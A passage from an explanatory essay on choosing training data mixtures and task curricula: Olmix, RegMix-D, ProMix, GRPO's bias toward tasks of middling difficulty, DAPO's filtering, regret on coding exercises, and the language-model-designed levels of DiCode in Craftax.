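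More recent methods mostly optimise an average. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI mixed data for its Olmo 3 models. The method trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted average over 52 tasks. In a test with 64 domains and 1-billion-parameter models, the resulting mixtures improved performance by about 12 percent over sampling each domain in proportion to its size. The best one matched that baseline's final performance in about a third as many steps. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the mixture change during training, using the small models' losses at several stages instead of only at the end. With a 1-billion-parameter target model, the paper reports better results than DoReMi across 13 tasks.

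A developer who has chosen 52 tasks is no longer choosing under ignorance, because the tasks represent the conditions of use. The average still has the main weakness of insufficient reason. *Olmix* counts subtasks, such as individual programming languages, as separate tasks, so a benchmark gets more weight if its makers divided it into more parts. A good average also doesn't show how the model would do on a kind of text that the tasks leave out.

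Excess loss is still used in robotics, where *ProMix* (2026) applies it to mixtures of recorded demonstrations from different robots. Its average success rate was 76.2 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for equal shares and about 75 percent for an earlier excess-loss method. The difference between the two excess-loss methods is too small to show that either is better. When the researchers removed the reference model, the weights kept concentrating on one domain and left too little for the rest, as the two-domain example would lead us to expect for raw loss. Even with a reference model, the weights collapsed onto one domain within about 25,000 steps unless the researchers added a penalty to keep them spread out.

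### Choosing tasks for reinforcement learning

After learning from text, many language models go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. Each task is a level in the sense used so far. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed set of tasks soon stops matching the model's ability. Tasks that are too hard can make training unstable, and tasks that are too easy bring little improvement.

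One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes this problem easy to see. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm reinforces attempt i in proportion to

(rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A task that the model solves half the time gives mixed results in 99 percent of such groups, but one that it solves 1 percent of the time does so in only 8 percent.

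GRPO therefore favours tasks of middling difficulty even if the designer draws them uniformly, much as learnability, p(1 − p), does. With many attempts per task, and ignoring the algorithm's limits on update size, the expected update for a task with success rate p is the gradient of p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO still raises an average over all tasks, but of 2 arcsin √p rather than p. This objective has the additive form in Maskin's proof, but its function g is curved instead of linear. Going from 0 to 1 percent on a task raises the objective about ten times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent.

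DAPO, a successor to GRPO, discards tasks on which all attempts get the same score and draws others until it has a full batch. The discarded tasks would have added nothing to the update, so the filter makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. This speeds up learning but does not address robustness. If a model always fails one kind of task, neither algorithm gives it a training signal from those tasks, although minimax regret would select them if they are solvable.

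Regret is easier to calculate for programming exercises than for robots. If an exercise comes with a solution that passes its tests, the best possible reward is known to be 1, and the model's regret is 1 − p. The designer could then rank exercises by true regret, as Rutherford and colleagues did with solvable levels, and give the model hints or easier versions of those it never solves. Without a verified solution, she can't tell whether an exercise is hard or has a broken test.

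Language models can also write the levels. In Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the trained agent is an ordinary game-playing network, and a language model designs its curriculum. The game is Craftax, in which the agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight its way through dungeons. Their system, DiCode, repeats the following steps:

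1. Pick an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if it has any, the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, favour levels with high learnability.
2. Give the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates, and ask for a new level.
3. Have the language model turn its description into a program that sets the layout, the rules and the goal, and discard programs that fail to run.
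4. Train the agent on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the full game, which always gets 20 percent of the practice.

The selection in step 1 targets points where the existing levels jump from manageable to too hard, so that the language model can add levels of intermediate difficulty. ACCEL edits levels at random, whereas the language model can make specific changes for a purpose, such as removing the agent's starting supplies or weakening an enemy. DiCode's average return was 17 percent higher than that of the strongest competing method. Its agents also sometimes won late fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won.

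Both numbers measure performance in the full game, which Mitsides and colleagues chose in advance as the target. Their objective is average return in that game, and they use learnability only to help the agent reach it sooner. They claim no guarantee for the levels where the agent does worst, and neither the average return nor the new victories test for one.
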